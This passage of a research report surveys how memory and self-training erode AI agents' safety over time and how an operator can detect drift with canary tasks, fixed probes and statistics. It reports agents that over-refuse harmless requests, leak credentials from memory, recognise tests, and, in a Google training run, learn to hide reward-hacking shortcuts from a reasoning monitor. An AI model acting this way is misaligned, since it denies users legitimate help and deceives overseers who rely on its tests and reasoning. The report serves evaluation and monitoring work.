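If the memory lacks examples of refusals, adding some should help. Zhao and colleagues let agents learn from 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones, and varied whether the memory kept only refusals of the harmful tasks, only completions, or both. With GPT-4o on web tasks, attack success rose throughout the run when the memory kept only completions. Storing refusals largely prevented the rise, even alongside completions. But the agents then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had begun to refuse too much.

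This result is consistent with the agent repeating what it did before, whether that was proceeding or declining, without learning when to do which. Arike and colleagues suspected something similar when their investment agents kept copying their own earlier trades. A shop monitoring its agent should therefore test harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, an agent that had started refusing customers' valid claims would appear to have become safer.

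Ratings can also cause harm by leading agents to repeat actions that worked before. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and how well they had gone. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had succeeded before but now harmed the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Execution bias would not predict this error, since the agent did too little. It followed the action with the best record and ignored how the new case differed. Telling agents to treat memories as references reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

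Neither explanation covers self-training, which leaves no stored lessons for the model to read. Shao and colleagues suggest that further training, including self-training, easily erodes safety because developers add it late in training and only superficially. They did not test this hypothesis, and some later results do not fit it well.

### Replications, improvements and newer models

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the self-training experiments in *ANCHOR* as a baseline for their own supervision method. After training with Absolute Zero, attack success rose in three of four Qwen2.5 models and fell slightly in the fourth, from 20.9% to 19.7%. Periodic tests of the smallest model up to step 140 showed temporary drops in performance but no lasting collapse. The researchers also trained two models with R-Zero, a related method in which one model sets problems for another. Attack success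 fell in both, from 20.1% to 16.0% in Qwen3-4B and from 19.2% to 12.8% in Qwen3-8B.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the same two models resist misleading lessons from memory, using a benchmark from Shao's group. After training, resistance fell from 56.1% to 29.3% in the smaller model and from 61.0% to 34.1% in the larger one. An operator who tracked only harmful requests would have missed this decline and concluded that training made both models safer.

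Shao and colleagues found similarly mixed results for an agent that operates a computer. After it trained on tasks of increasing difficulty, the share of risky tasks it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. The test had only 140 cases in ten categories, so the figures for single categories are rough, but an overall score would not show differences this large.

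In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four agent systems that write reusable skills, including Claude Code and Codex, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. These agents were also given harmful tasks, unlike the agents that learned only from harmless work. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends a programmer's private settings to an outside address, and tells the agent to save it as the team's standard. In a later session, a user asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the one that leaks the settings.

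Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences that alternate harmful tasks with related harmless ones. At the end of each sequence, they erased everything except the agent's saved skills and gave it three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, but in six of them no harm carried over to the final tasks. An unsafe skill causes harm only if the agent later retrieves and follows it. In OpenClaw, one of the four systems, checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it retrieved them reduced harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%.

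In this experiment, learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A company that judged its agent only by completed work would often have seen it improve without noticing that it was also becoming more dangerous.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Violations increased with longer memories in all seven pairings of model and agent platform tested. However, they stayed roughly level in office assistants that relied mainly on recent messages.

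### How closely the experiments resemble real use

None of these experiments followed a commercial agent serving real customers. The service simulation is the closest to the shop, but a model wrote its complaints and another prompt produced its ratings. The rater prompt that Shao and colleagues print describes a customer who gives high scores only to a sales representative who lies about a drone. If the simulation used a similar rater, the agent learned under much worse incentives than most shops would create. Real customers reward unjustified refunds too, but they also value correct answers and prompt delivery.

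The safety tests also differ from the shop's work because they use requests that customers rarely make of a refund agent, such as writing ransomware or pouring water on an alarm clock. The right answer to such requests is clear, so a judge model can score the responses consistently. When Mao and colleagues checked this for their own tasks, their independent judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 93.6% of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. A judge may do less well with a disputed refund, where the correct answer depends on the details of a policy.

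Most of the repeated tests used small or older models. The gradual decline appeared in models with 7 billion parameters, and the sudden change in a model released in 2024. The longest run used only Qwen3-32B and covered a little over 800 steps, while a busy shop might close that many cases in a day.

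## Canary tasks and fixed probe sets

To track its own agent's values, an organisation needs test cases that resemble its daily work and that it can repeat for months and score the same way each time. A canary task is a probe designed for this. It looks like ordinary work, but the tester knows in advance what the unsafe outcome would be and can easily recognise it. The name comes from the canaries that miners once took underground to warn them of gas.

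For example, the shop invents a customer who signed for a parcel last Tuesday. She writes, in the same tone as any other complaint, that it never came and that she wants her money back. The shop's policy forbids refunds on signed-for parcels, so the agent fails if it calls the refund function for her order. A short script can find that call in the log, so no judge has to interpret the reply. The script needs to cover every action that amounts to a refund, because otherwise an agent that sent her a voucher for the full price would pass.

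Canary tasks are different from canary strings and canary releases. A canary string is a planted secret that proves a leak if it appears in the wrong place. For example, the shop could give its invented customer a street name that exists nowhere else. If that name turned up in a message to another customer, the agent must have passed on her address. In a canary release, the operator gives new software to a few users first and watches for trouble. If the shop switched on a reorganised memory for 2% of its customers, any failure would affect real people, whereas a canary task involves only an invented customer.

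### Testing frozen copies of a memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues designed a protocol to show how much unsafe behaviour an agent's memory causes, and how that amount changes as the memory grows. It has five steps:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first n interactions from a stream of work, so that it builds the memory it would have had at that point.
2. Freeze the memory and give the agent a fixed set of probes, saving nothing from them.
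3. Give the same probes to the same model, with the same settings but no memory.
4. Compare the two answers to each probe.
5. Repeat with a larger n.

A violation counts as memory-induced if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. The result at each checkpoint is

q(n) = probes with a memory-induced violation ÷ all probes

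Only the memory differs between one checkpoint and the next, so a rise in q(n) should come from what the agent has stored. The no-memory control also helps detect faults in the test itself. Its violation rate should stay level apart from chance variation, so a larger change probably means that the model or the judge has changed.

The measure q(n) counts only the harm that memory does. Memory can also prevent violations. For example, the agent could have a stored note that a customer is not allowed to see certain records. Suppose that out of 100 probes, 15 go wrong only with memory and 10 go wrong only without it. Then q is 15%, but memory causes a net increase of only five violations. An operator deciding whether to keep the memory needs both q and the net increase.

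### Why counting violations in real work can mislead

Counting violations in an agent's daily work, without using fixed probes, can mislead an operator about whether the agent's growing memory is making it less safe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested this with the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They had an agent draft replies to 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001 and counted the unsafe ones. The total rose over the months both for an agent with memory and for one without.

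A running total of violations can't fall, so its rise means little. Its slope is more informative, but it also depended on the emails. As Enron approached collapse, its employees sent more emails about more sensitive subjects, which would have given any agent more chances to disclose something it shouldn't. The agents with memory accumulated more violations than the one without, which shows that memory does harm, but we can't tell whether the harm per email grew, because the emails kept changing.

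### Results for eight memory designs

The main experiments used some of the Enron mailboxes and two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office. The invented streams were useful because language models have probably seen the Enron emails in training. The researchers compared eight memory designs. Some kept everything, others kept only recent messages, and several wrote summaries or searched the whole store for entries similar in meaning to the new message. The researchers gave each agent the same 40 probes every 200 interactions.

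Memory designs that searched widely and kept entries long caused more violations as they filled up. On the two invented streams, their rates of memory-induced violations reached about 0.3 to 0.5, or 12 to 20 of the 40 probes. The rate for a short-term design that favoured recent messages stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, but the designs ranked in the same order.

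Summaries could cause violations that no single stored message would have caused. In one case, an agent processed two authorised emails that gave one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarised them as a severance range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which was in neither email. In the shop, a note that merged several refunds into a typical amount could have the same effect.

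To test whether the order of events mattered, the researchers shuffled the interactions, first in blocks of 50 and then individually, while keeping the number of interactions and the probes fixed. The upward trend persisted in both cases, although shuffling individual interactions substantially lowered the rate for a design that arranges its memory as a tree. How much an agent has stored therefore seems to matter more than the order in which it stored it. This makes plotting results against the amount of saved experience at least as useful to an operator as plotting them against calendar time.

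The exact rates are less reliable than the trend. The judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a human annotator checked its work on 855 pairs of answers. The annotator agreed with 81 of the 161 violations that the judge attributed to memory and found none that it had missed, so the published rates are upper limits. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes raise every checkpoint equally and cannot create a trend. But the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the safe answers written without memory and 17% of those written with it, so its false alarms might also increase as the agent retrieves more. The annotator's labels do support the basic comparison, with 83 of the 855 answers written without memory labeled unsafe and 177 of the 855 written with it.

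### Canary strings in OpenClaw

A second experiment, which needed no judge, used OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, where agents can run commands on a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. The researchers put unique strings where passwords and other credentials would be. An agent could read the files containing these strings for its work, but a violation occurred if any of the strings appeared in its reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls. Checking all three mattered because an agent might leave a string out of its reply and still copy it into a file.

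In one scenario, a developer asks for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to do it. When the developer asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes credentials. The researchers gave agents 20 tasks of this kind and surrounded the note with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless developer conversations. The note did not change, so the experiment measured whether the rest of the memory made the agent more likely to follow it.

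Violations consistently rose as the memory grew longer, most steeply with Claude Haiku 4.5 and least steeply with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, so a model's test results on one platform do not reliably predict its behaviour on another. No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the increase. Safety instructions may have less influence in a longer text, and routine talk about configurations may make handling credentials seem normal. The experiment cannot separate these, because the added conversations were both long and about configurations. Adding equally long conversations on an unrelated topic, such as holiday plans, would help separate them. The rates are also coarse, since each of the 20 tasks accounts for five percentage points.

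### Probes that have already caused failures

Al-Tawaha and colleagues drew one set of harmless probes at random and filled another with probes that had led at least one memory design to a violation in a pilot run. A shop may want to choose its probes the second way. An agent will refuse to write ransomware both before and after a small change in its priorities, so such requests will miss the change. A case that the agent only just gets right is more likely to reveal it.

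The failure rate on these probes does not directly measure how often customers' messages go wrong. An agent could fail 40% of probes chosen because agents fail them and still mishandle only a tiny share of ordinary messages. Choosing probes this way can also exaggerate the trend. If the agents in the pilot had full memories, for example, the selection would favour probes that go wrong only when the memory is full. The random set, which guards against this bias, showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

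Keeping only the probes that an agent failed in a pilot run can also create a false improvement, because some of those failures were chance. Suppose that an agent has a 5% chance of failing each of 1,000 probes. It fails about 50 in the pilot, and the shop keeps those. The next week, the unchanged agent fails two or three of the 50 and seems to have improved enormously. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured a model's behaviour before and after training on harmful medical advice. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and Kaplan kept the two that had changed most, then wrote new questions for them. The model's tendency to decline extra resources or power fell by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run, but by 12 on the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select for large effects,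 although the first estimate was also imprecise. The shop can avoid this problem by running the selected probes again on the release-day agent and using only the new results as the baseline.

Past failures can also be a poor guide to new ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when OpenAI released a new model. Of the 13 cases they examined in which the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, prompts that had caused misbehaviour in earlier models predicted the right direction in seven, about as good as chance. A shop should therefore keep its difficult probes for sensitivity, add a random sample of ordinary cases, and report the two rates separately.

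### Keeping a probe set usable for months

The agent must not learn from the tests, and switching off its memory while they run may not be enough. If test sessions are stored with real ones, a scheduled process like Anthropic's "dreaming" could draw lessons from them a week later. The shop should store test transcripts where no learning process reads them, and compare the memory files before and after each test.

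A probe set can become a less reliable test even if the agent saves nothing. Employees who know the cases may write prompts that happen to solve them, or the wording may end up in a newer model's training data. The shop can guard against this by regularly replacing some items with equivalent ones.

Two test items can be equivalent because one paraphrases the other or because they pose the same conflict in different cases. Kaplan had a separate model write six paraphrases of each question and reviewed them before use. Paraphrases make an item harder to memorise and show whether the answer depends on the wording. Because answers to the six versions tend to agree, they aren't independent evidence, so Kaplan treats the question as the unit in the statistics. To broaden the test, the shop also needs new cases with the same conflict, such as a customer who signed for a lamp and another whose neighbour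 signed for a coat. These should still be written as customers' emails, since models' choices can change with the setting.

New items may be harder or easier than the old ones, which would create a false jump in the results. If the shop still has its release-day checkpoint, it can measure the difference by giving both sets to that agent:

adjusted rate = current agent's rate on the new set + (release agent's rate on the old set − release agent's rate on the new set)

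Suppose the release-day agent follows the policy in 96% of the old cases and 91% of the new ones, so the new set is five percentage points harder. If the current agent scores 79% on the new set, its adjusted rate is 84%. This correction assumes that the new cases are harder by the same amount for both agents, which may not be true if the current agent has changed in a way that affects only some kinds of case.

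The shop should also keep a few permanent items in every version of the set, in case the supplier withdraws the original model. Makers of school and university entrance exams use common questions in the same way to link one year's paper to the next. If the overall score drops when the shop introduces new items but the score on the permanent items stays the same, the new items are probably harder.

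Permanent items are also the most likely to leak. The shop can check for this by comparing the agent's scores on permanent and fresh items. If the release-day agent did equally well on both but the current agent does much better on the permanent items, it has probably benefited from seeing them before, and the shop should retire them.

Planted tasks cover only the failures that someone has imagined, so the shop should also review a random sample of real cases each week, and it can add cases that look risky. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that uses a message and the memories retrieved for it to predict, before the agent answers, whether a violation will follow. It caught 97% of violations in the medical stream and 98% in the registrar's, but its other scores imply that roughly half or more of its warnings were false. That is acceptable for choosing cases to review, but the shop must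 keep these cases apart from the random sample, or the sample's violation rate will mostly reflect how the monitor chooses.

### From stable canary results to stable behaviour

Suppose the shop has done all this, and its agent has passed 96% of canary tasks every week for six months. The manager concludes that the agent still treats customers as it did at release. This follows only if the canary tasks cover the kinds of cases where the agent's behaviour might have changed, the agent treats planted cases like real ones, and the shop runs the tests with the same settings that customers get.

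A model's settings can greatly affect its behavior. In one of Kaplan's experiments, three-quarters of the training data for an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, was harmful medical advice. When the model could reason before answering, it behaved almost exactly like a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the share of aligned answers about resources and power was 30 points lower. A test with reasoning on would have passed a model that behaved much worse without it. Operators change this setting, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. The shop should run its canary tasks with reasoning on and off, or at least rerun them whenever the setting changes.

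It is harder to establish whether the agent treats planted and real cases alike, because current models can often tell them apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. In a 2025 study that Li and colleagues build on, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

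A canary task might be harder to spot than a public benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, a 2026 paper, lists three ways a model may recognize a test. It may notice the rigid format of an exam question, remember a published test, or infer from the context that someone is testing a particular ability. The shop can avoid the first two by writing its own cases in the style of customers' emails. The third remains, because a case designed to set two considerations against each other may look too neat. Anthropic checks for artificial-looking tasks by comparing a test transcript with a set of real ones.

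These studies show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that a model doing a task considers whether it is being tested, or that it would act differently if it did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a 2026 study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness the researchers measured.

OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing organisation Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in early tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the tests provided much evidence.

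Other results are more reassuring. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Kaplan's own probes averaged 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, but answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others. This is weak evidence for the shop, since nearly all the probes were recognisable as tests, and comparing them cannot show how the model would behave on a case it believed was real.

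For repeated testing, the important question is whether recognition changes over time. Take the worst case, in which the agent never breaks the policy when it recognises a test. If r is the share of canary tasks it recognises and d is its violation rate in similar real cases, then

observed violation rate = (1 − r) × d

If d doubles from 4% to 8% over six months while r rises from zero to one half, the observed rate is 4% at both times and the canary series looks stable. If r had stayed at any constant value below one, the observed rate would have doubled along with d.

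### Does memory make tests easier to recognise?

None of these studies measured how recognition changes as an agent's memory grows. The closest evidence comes from Kaplan, who put 100 exchanges in the prompt before each probe, written as if the model had answered them itself. Without these exchanges, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested on 11 to 15% of probes, including after training on medical advice. The figure was 39% with 100 correct medical answers in the prompt and 75% with 100 harmful ones.

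The exchanges did not come from the model's own work, and a probe about power or resources must have seemed strange after 100 medical questions. Kaplan also saw the data before choosing which words counted as mentions of being tested. The result shows that a prompt's content can greatly affect how often a model mentions being tested, but not that ordinary memories would have this effect. The answers did not get worse as mentions increased. The harmful exchanges caused no measurable drift, but they may not have affected the model, or it may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

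Memory could make canary tasks easier or harder for a real agent to recognize. An agent that remembers thousands of real complaints might notice that an invented customer has no order history. But a canary task also looks more like real work when it arrives alongside the agent's usual memories than when it arrives in an empty test environment. The shop can measure the net effect with the method of Li and colleagues. At each checkpoint, it would show a temporary copy of the agent a mixture of real and planted cases, with and without memory, and ask which are tests. If the AUROC rises from one checkpoint to the next, the shop should trust a flat canary series less.

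### Replaying real cases and comparing the two series

Evaluators can avoid artificial tests by reusing real work. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rates with those after the model's release. Replaying conversations this way gave the right direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for prompts chosen for past failures. The models also showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones.

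Replay was less good at predicting exact rates. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it did no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of them barely changed. It also underestimated one kind of cheating, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay environment differed from the real one, particularly in how tools behaved. An agent that looks up orders depends heavily on its tools, so the shop would have to restore the order database to its state at the time of each complaint.

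If an adaptive agent dealt with a complaint in March and saved a lesson from it, replaying that complaint in June partly tests whether the agent remembers it. The shop could keep a small random share of real cases out of the agent's memory and replay only those. Giving them to both the release-day agent and the current one would show what the accumulated memory has changed. An outside evaluator without access to private records could use public conversations. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection, and Williams and colleagues describe the predictions as weaker but still informative.

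The shop can also compare its canary results with its reviews of real cases. Suppose the agent fails 4% of canary tasks every month, but the share of real refund decisions that break the policy rises from 3% to 9%. The customers may have changed, or the agent may have changed in a way that the canary tasks missed. To find out, the shop runs the release-day agent on the recent cases. If that agent also breaks the policy in 9% of them, the cases have become harder. If it breaks the policy in only 3%, the current agent has got worse.

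If reviews of real cases show a decline that the canary tasks missed, the shop has to find out why. It can take real cases that the current agent got wrong and rewrite them as canary tasks, with invented names and orders. If the agent gets these wrong too, the old set lacked cases of this kind. If it now gets them right, something about the form of the canary tasks affects its behaviour, plausibly because it recognises them as tests. Agreement between the canary results and the reviews is weaker evidence than disagreement, because reviewers can miss the same violations that the designers of the canary tasks failed to imagine.

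### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also measure a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a 2026 study of six models, trained a simple classifier on these numbers to separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. Unlike questioning the model, this method does not depend on honest answers. It can show that the model's activations differ between tests and real use, but not that the difference affects its behaviour. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes too. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment of this kind, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then made it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its activations.

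Activations can also reveal changes that answers do not. In the model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful, Kaplan found that an internal measure linked to power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in a model trained only on harmful advice, although the answers with reasoning on had hardly changed. But training on correct advice had already moved the same measure about twice as far as the harmful content did, without making the model's behaviour worse. A change in activations is therefore a reason to investigate, but it must be compared with the effect of harmless training before anyone can call it a decline.

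Companies that rent out models do not usually give customers access to activations, which is the practical obstacle for the shop. Measurements of a frozen model will never change unless they include the memories that the agent would retrieve.

### When training uses the test

A measure can also stop working because someone uses it to improve the agent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions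 rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs tracked the number of shortcuts exactly, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them undisclosed, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them undisclosed. Google also examined a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

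Training on test-like questions can have a similar effect on answers. Kaplan recounts a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then behaved badly in other ways. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it did well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

This problem can arise even if the shop doesn't train a model. If canary results count towards the ratings the agent learns from, the agent will keep whatever lessons help it pass. Employees can cause the same problem if they try ten ways of tidying up the memory and keep the one with the best canary score. Part of that score will be luck, and part may come from changes that help only with those tasks. The shop can use one set of canary tasks to find and repair faults, and keep a second set that neither the agent nor the people repairing it ever see. Once anyone has used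 a task from the second set to choose a repair, the shop has to move it to the first set and write a replacement.

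## Telling drift from noise

Even an agent that has not changed will score differently from one test to the next. If the shop's agent passes 96 of 100 canary tasks one week and 94 the next, the two extra failures may be due to chance. Before the shop can attribute a change in scores to drift, it needs to know how much scores vary when the agent stays the same and how small a change its test can detect.

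### Setting a baseline

The most direct way to measure ordinary variation is to test the release-day agent repeatedly. Before the agent saves its first lesson, the shop runs the same 100 tasks on ten fresh copies over several days. Suppose the copies pass 96, 95, 97, 96, 94, 96, 97, 95, 96 and 98 tasks. The average is 96, and the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, is about 1.2 tasks.

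Shop B's fall to 84 is about ten standard deviations, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. Shop A's slow decline is harder to judge. Its week 2 score of 93 is lower than all ten baseline scores, but an eleventh run of an unchanged agent would be the lowest about one time in eleven. Its week 3 score of 92 is much stronger evidence of drift, because it is more than three standard deviations below the average.

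Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes monitoring in similar steps: choose a score, estimate how it behaves under reference conditions, and look for lasting departures. Xie also warns that successive interactions depend on one another, because earlier answers and feedback shape later prompts. Ten bad refunds in live work might all come from one customer who keeps writing back, and counting them as ten independent failures would overstate the evidence. Giving each probe to a separate copy of the agent prevents one answer from influencing the next.

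When the shop approves a change, such as a new time limit on returns, it should measure a new baseline and keep the old one. The approved change then doesn't cause a false alarm, and the shop can still see how far the agent has moved since release.

### Where the variation comes from

Four things can move a score while the agent's values stay the same: the choice of probes, randomness in the answers, the wording of the probes, and the judge. The shop's 100 tasks are a sample of all the cases it might have written, and another 100 would give a somewhat different score. Models also choose their words partly at random, to a degree that developers control with a setting called temperature. If the shop uses n probes and collects k answers to each, then roughly

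variance of the score = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k)

B is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the chance of failure across probes, and W is the variance in the answers to a single probe. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time overall. If it always fails the same tenth of the probes, W is zero, and the shop learns nothing by repeating a probe. If it has a 10% chance of failing every probe, B is zero, and repeating a probe is as informative as using a new one. Most agents probably fall in between, so the shop learns less from ten answers to each of 100 probes than from one answer to each of 1,000.

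At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) still recommends retesting, because small numerical differences and unannounced model updates can change the answers. It also recommends accounting for caching by the provider, since a stored answer returned twice would look like perfect consistency.

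Trhlik and colleagues compared several sources of variation in how one model, Llama-3.3-70B, chose between countries. Its choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons when the setting changed, for example from a news article to a video script, and in 10% when only the wording changed. When only the temperature changed, they differed significantly in 5%, which is about what chance alone would produce because the test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The shop therefore probably gains more from keeping the setting of its probes fixed than from lowering the temperature.

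### Do models answer value questionnaires consistently?

Researchers have studied this kind of variation closely with questionnaires about values and personality. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, calls the findings on reliability mixed. Separating studies that repeated the same question from studies that changed its form makes the findings easier to reconcile.

Models give fairly consistent answers when asked the same question again. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) had eight models choose between pairs of values, such as security and tradition, at temperature 0. When retested, they made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Lee reports retesting after three to four weeks, but two of the models were first used in the last two days of the study period, too late for that interval. The result is therefore better evidence of low randomness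 than of stability over time.

Single answers can vary more than averages. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tested 50 models and found that repeated questions received exactly the same answer in 70.5% of pairs. The models' average scores on 35 questions that appeared in two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.915. That is near the top of the 0.716 to 0.931 range for people who retook personality tests in *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025). But this correlation shows only that the models kept roughly the same order. It would be just as high if every model had drifted by the same amount, so an operator needs to look at the change in its own agent's score.

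Evidence over longer periods is scarce. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites an older experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable for about four months and across two model versions. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found little variation over five runs in neutral conditions, but scores shifted when the researchers changed the location or events in the context. Agent systems were especially unstable in traits related to their tasks.

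Changing the form of a question has larger effects. Lee had each model write five different stories around the same conflict, and all five led to the same choice in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. Lee concludes that framing causes most of the instability, which is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because five answers are less likely to agree than two. A model that makes its usual choice 90% of the time will give five matching answers in about 59% of cases and two matching answers in 82%. The fair comparison is therefore nearer to 82% against at least 92%. Lee also reports that a majority of the five stories always agreed, but five answers to a two-option question always produce a majority.

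Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, shuffled the order of the questions 250 times at temperature 0. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models and found that most handled rewording about as consistently as people did. Reversing the order of the answer options made the models' answers much less consistent. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on a sexism questionnaire.

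A questionnaire that gives consistent results can still predict behaviour poorly. Jung and colleagues also had the models write reference letters and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models that scored lower for sexism or racism on the questionnaires tended to show more sexism or racism in these tasks. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned characters in long conversations. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed, but observers' ratings of the most strongly marked characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt's format. If the shop relied on a questionnaire, it could miss drift that its customers would notice.

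### How many probes a comparison needs

Suppose an agent passes all ten of its probes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10, which is 5% when p is about 26%. Ten clean results therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. A hundred clean results rule out rates above about 3%.

Detecting a change takes many more probes. Say the violation rate rises from p₁ = 2% to p₂ = 5%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call the power of the test, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of probes it needs at each checkpoint is approximately

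n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Each of the two checkpoints therefore needs roughly 585 independent probes.

The shop can manage with fewer if it gives the same probes both times and counts only those whose result flipped. This is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of probes that went from pass to fail and c the number that went from fail to pass. If the agent has not changed, both kinds of flip should be about equally common. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

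(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) > 3.84

Probes with the same result both times drop out of the comparison, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in difficulty. Suppose violations rise from 2% to 5% because 3.5% of probes go from pass to fail and 0.5% go from fail to pass. The shop then needs about 350 probes, each given twice. The number needed depends on how consistent each probe's results are. If the two results for each probe were unrelated, 6.8% of probes would change result and the shop would need about 590, so pairing would not reduce the number of probes.

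After self-training, one of the models that Shao and colleagues tested gave 18 fewer safe answers to the 400 HarmBench requests. They tested it at temperature 0, so this loss is probably not due to random sampling. The loss is weaker evidence that the model became less safe on harmful requests in general. If the two scores came from separate samples of 400 requests, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Under McNemar's test, which compares the two answers to each request, the drop would be significant if no more than 84 answers flipped, for example 51 to unsafe and 33 back to safe. The other models trained on problems they had set themselves all became less safe too, which is stronger evidence.

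The collapse near round 60 in the simulated service desk was measured with ten queries per test, which is enough to confirm a collapse but not a modest decline. With so few queries, the 3.84 rule is unreliable, and it is better to calculate the probabilities exactly. If the ten queries were the same each time and none turned safe, at least six would have to turn unsafe for the change to be significant. When flips in either direction are equally likely, the chance of six all going the same way is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3.1%, while for five it is 6.3%.

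The test results also cannot show that the agent was sound before round 60. An agent that gives unsafe answers 10% of the time will still answer all ten queries safely in about 35% of tests, so some of the harm may have begun earlier. More queries per test would have settled this for the one agent in the simulation, but the researchers would have had to repeat the whole simulation many times to learn how often such a collapse happens.

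### Four measures of drift

The sample sizes above assume that each answer either passes or fails. An agent's behaviour can also shift among several actions. Suppose the shop tests its agent on refund requests that the policy forbids, and gets these results:

| Action | At release | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the refund | 80% | 60% |
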